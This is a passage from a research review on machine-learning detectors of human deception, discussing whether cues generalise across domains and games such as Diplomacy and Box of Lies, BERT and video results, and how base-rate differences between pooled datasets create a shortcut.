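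The other evidence for universal signs of deception is also weaker than it looks. Among detectors trained on all five domains, those that did better on one domain usually did better on others, but good training settings would have that effect even if the domains had nothing in common. All five domains also share 17 useful features, including the words "and", "of" and "the". However, the list doesn't show whether each feature indicates deception or honesty, and the same feature can indicate deception in one domain and honesty in another.

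Training BERT on all the domains together did not improve its results on the hardest ones. It should have helped if the domains shared strong signs of deception. BERT's F1 was 0.706 on product reviews and 0.582 on political statements, compared with 0.708 and 0.594 after training on each alone. Political statements may be a special case, because fact-checkers at PolitiFact labeled them by whether they were accurate, not by whether the speaker believed them.

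### Adding games to the pool

In *Lying Through One's Teeth*, Yeh and Ku (2021) tested detectors across seven datasets, including the games Diplomacy, Mafiascum and Box of Lies. Detectors did better, both on their own dataset and on others, when the training data had many different kinds of strong cues. The number of strong cues mattered less. This would favour a varied dataset over one in which every lie concerns the same few decisions. Yeh and Ku also note that some datasets, including Mafiascum and the courtroom clips, label liars rather than individual lies.

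Training video-based detectors on several datasets instead of one has made little difference. Guo and colleagues kept Box of Lies for testing and report a best average accuracy of 58.58% after training on one dataset and 59.13% after training on several. A training method designed to help with new domains raised this to 59.69%.

Pooling games would also create a new shortcut, because their rules produce such different shares of lies. Suppose a pool has 1,000 statements from Box of Lies, of which 79.8% are lies, and 1,000 messages from Diplomacy, of which 5.1% are lies (the shares Velutharambath and Klinger give). A program that could only tell the television show from the board game would be right 87% of the time if it called every Box of Lies statement a lie and every Diplomacy message honest.

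Researchers can remove this shortcut by discarding items until every dataset has the same share of lies, as Soldner and colleagues did within Box of Lies. They could then leave one game out of training and report the AUROC on it. A good score would be much harder to explain by vocabulary or the share of lies, though a poor one could still mean that the label means something different in that game.
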